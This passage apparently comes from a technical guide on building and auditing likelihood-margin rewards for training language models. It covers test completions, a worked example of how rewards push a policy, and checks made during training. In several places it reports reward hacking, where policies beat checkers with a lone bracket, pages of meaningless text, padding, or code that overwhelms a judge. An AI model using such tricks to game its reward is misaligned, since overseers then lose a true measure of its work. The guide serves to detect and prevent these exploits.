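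| Right, with reference and distractor swapped | 0.90 | 0.01 | −4.50 | −4.51 | −9.12 | Below the baseline, margin reversed |

No column passes. The raw margin ranks the denial above the right completion, and so does the log-sigmoid, though only slightly. Adding the reference term moves the denial back below the right completion but puts the vague completion far above the empty one. The completion with wrong reasoning scores well in every column because the score depends mostly on the stated answer. If the scorer is given only the text before the answer, the passage about cracked lips and a sore tongue gets the same −1.95 margin as the wrong completion. A designer could score only that text, add a correctness gate that gives the vague, denying and wrong completions no reward, and use the margin to rank the completions that pass.

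When the score is a likelihood margin, swapping the reference and the distractor always flips its sign, so this row only tests the code. When a judge or a trained reward model supplies the score, the row also tests whether the scorer favours the answer that comes first or looks like a reference. It is useful to add questions whose correct answer is riboflavin and whose distractor is thiamine, because a cue tied to one form of answer will show up there.

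A few more rows are worth adding to the test set. Arunkumar and colleagues included a padded explanation among their six types of test text, and the padding check failed on it before training began. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker on correct actions altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. Here, a paraphrase of the right completion should keep its score, and the same text with one false step should score lower. In an early version of Gaia2, an agent in training learned to overwhelm the judge with strings of complex code, so the set should also include a lone bracket and a page of nonsense. If a judge accepts nonsense equally for both answers, the margin stays at zero, which would be an advantage over scoring against the reference alone.

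The failures are not equally urgent. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability during training. In their simplest case, the push on an output is

push = probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the policy writes a vague completion 60% of the time, a wrong one 35% and a right one 5%, and the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.35. Multiplying each completion's probability by its reward minus this average gives a push of 0.09 on the vague completion and 0.03 on the right one, so the policy drifts towards vagueness. If the vague completion gets 0 instead, the average falls to 0.05, the push on the right completion rises to 0.05, and the push on the vague one becomes −0.03. Under-rewarding a mediocre output can therefore speed up learning, which is an argument for using a distractor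 hard enough that vague text gets no reward.

Shang and colleagues also show that errors on very improbable outputs hardly matter. Their proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt, and it applies only to outputs whose probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. It therefore doesn't justify dropping the odd rows. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy learned to beat a trained checker by outputting a single bracket or long meaningless text, and the problem became visible only after about 450 iterations.

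Handwritten rows cover exploits that the policy hasn't found yet. To find exploits it already uses, the designer can follow Zhang and sample 16 completions per prompt from the starting policy, then read those that score well but that an independent grader marks wrong.

### Checks while the policy trains

The most direct check on cues and denials is to measure the margin on a second set of distractors that is never used in the reward. These should come from a different source, for example the policy's own errors if the training distractors are edits. If the margin rises on the training distractors but not on the held-out ones, the policy has learned something about the training distractors rather than the subject of the question.

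The fits to the reference and to the distractor should be plotted separately, because the margin alone doesn't show which one changed. In healthy training, the fit to the reference rises, at least until the right answer is nearly certain. Plots of length, entropy and the share of groups with almost equal rewards help detect padding, trivial text and saturation, respectively, and require no extra computation.

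An independent grader should also read a sample of answers at each checkpoint. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used GPT-4o on 1,000 training questions per checkpoint, and the gap between its verdicts and the training reward showed that the checker had been hacked. The grader should mark correctness, soundness of reasoning and irrelevant material separately, because a single overall grade can hide padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tried their padding model on real access policies, it had the highest combined score of all the variants (0.779) because it cited almost every feature that mattered, and only its precision (0.702) revealed the padding.

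The grader may become less reliable as policies improve. Zhang had language models judge programs that pass weak tests, without running them. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 at separating the small policy's wrong programs from right ones, but only 0.62 on programs it had written itself. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 and 0.64. The two did no better on each other's programs, so the more likely explanation is that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. Audits of a strong policy should also use evidence other than a judge's reading, such as more thorough tests or human checks of the claims against a source.
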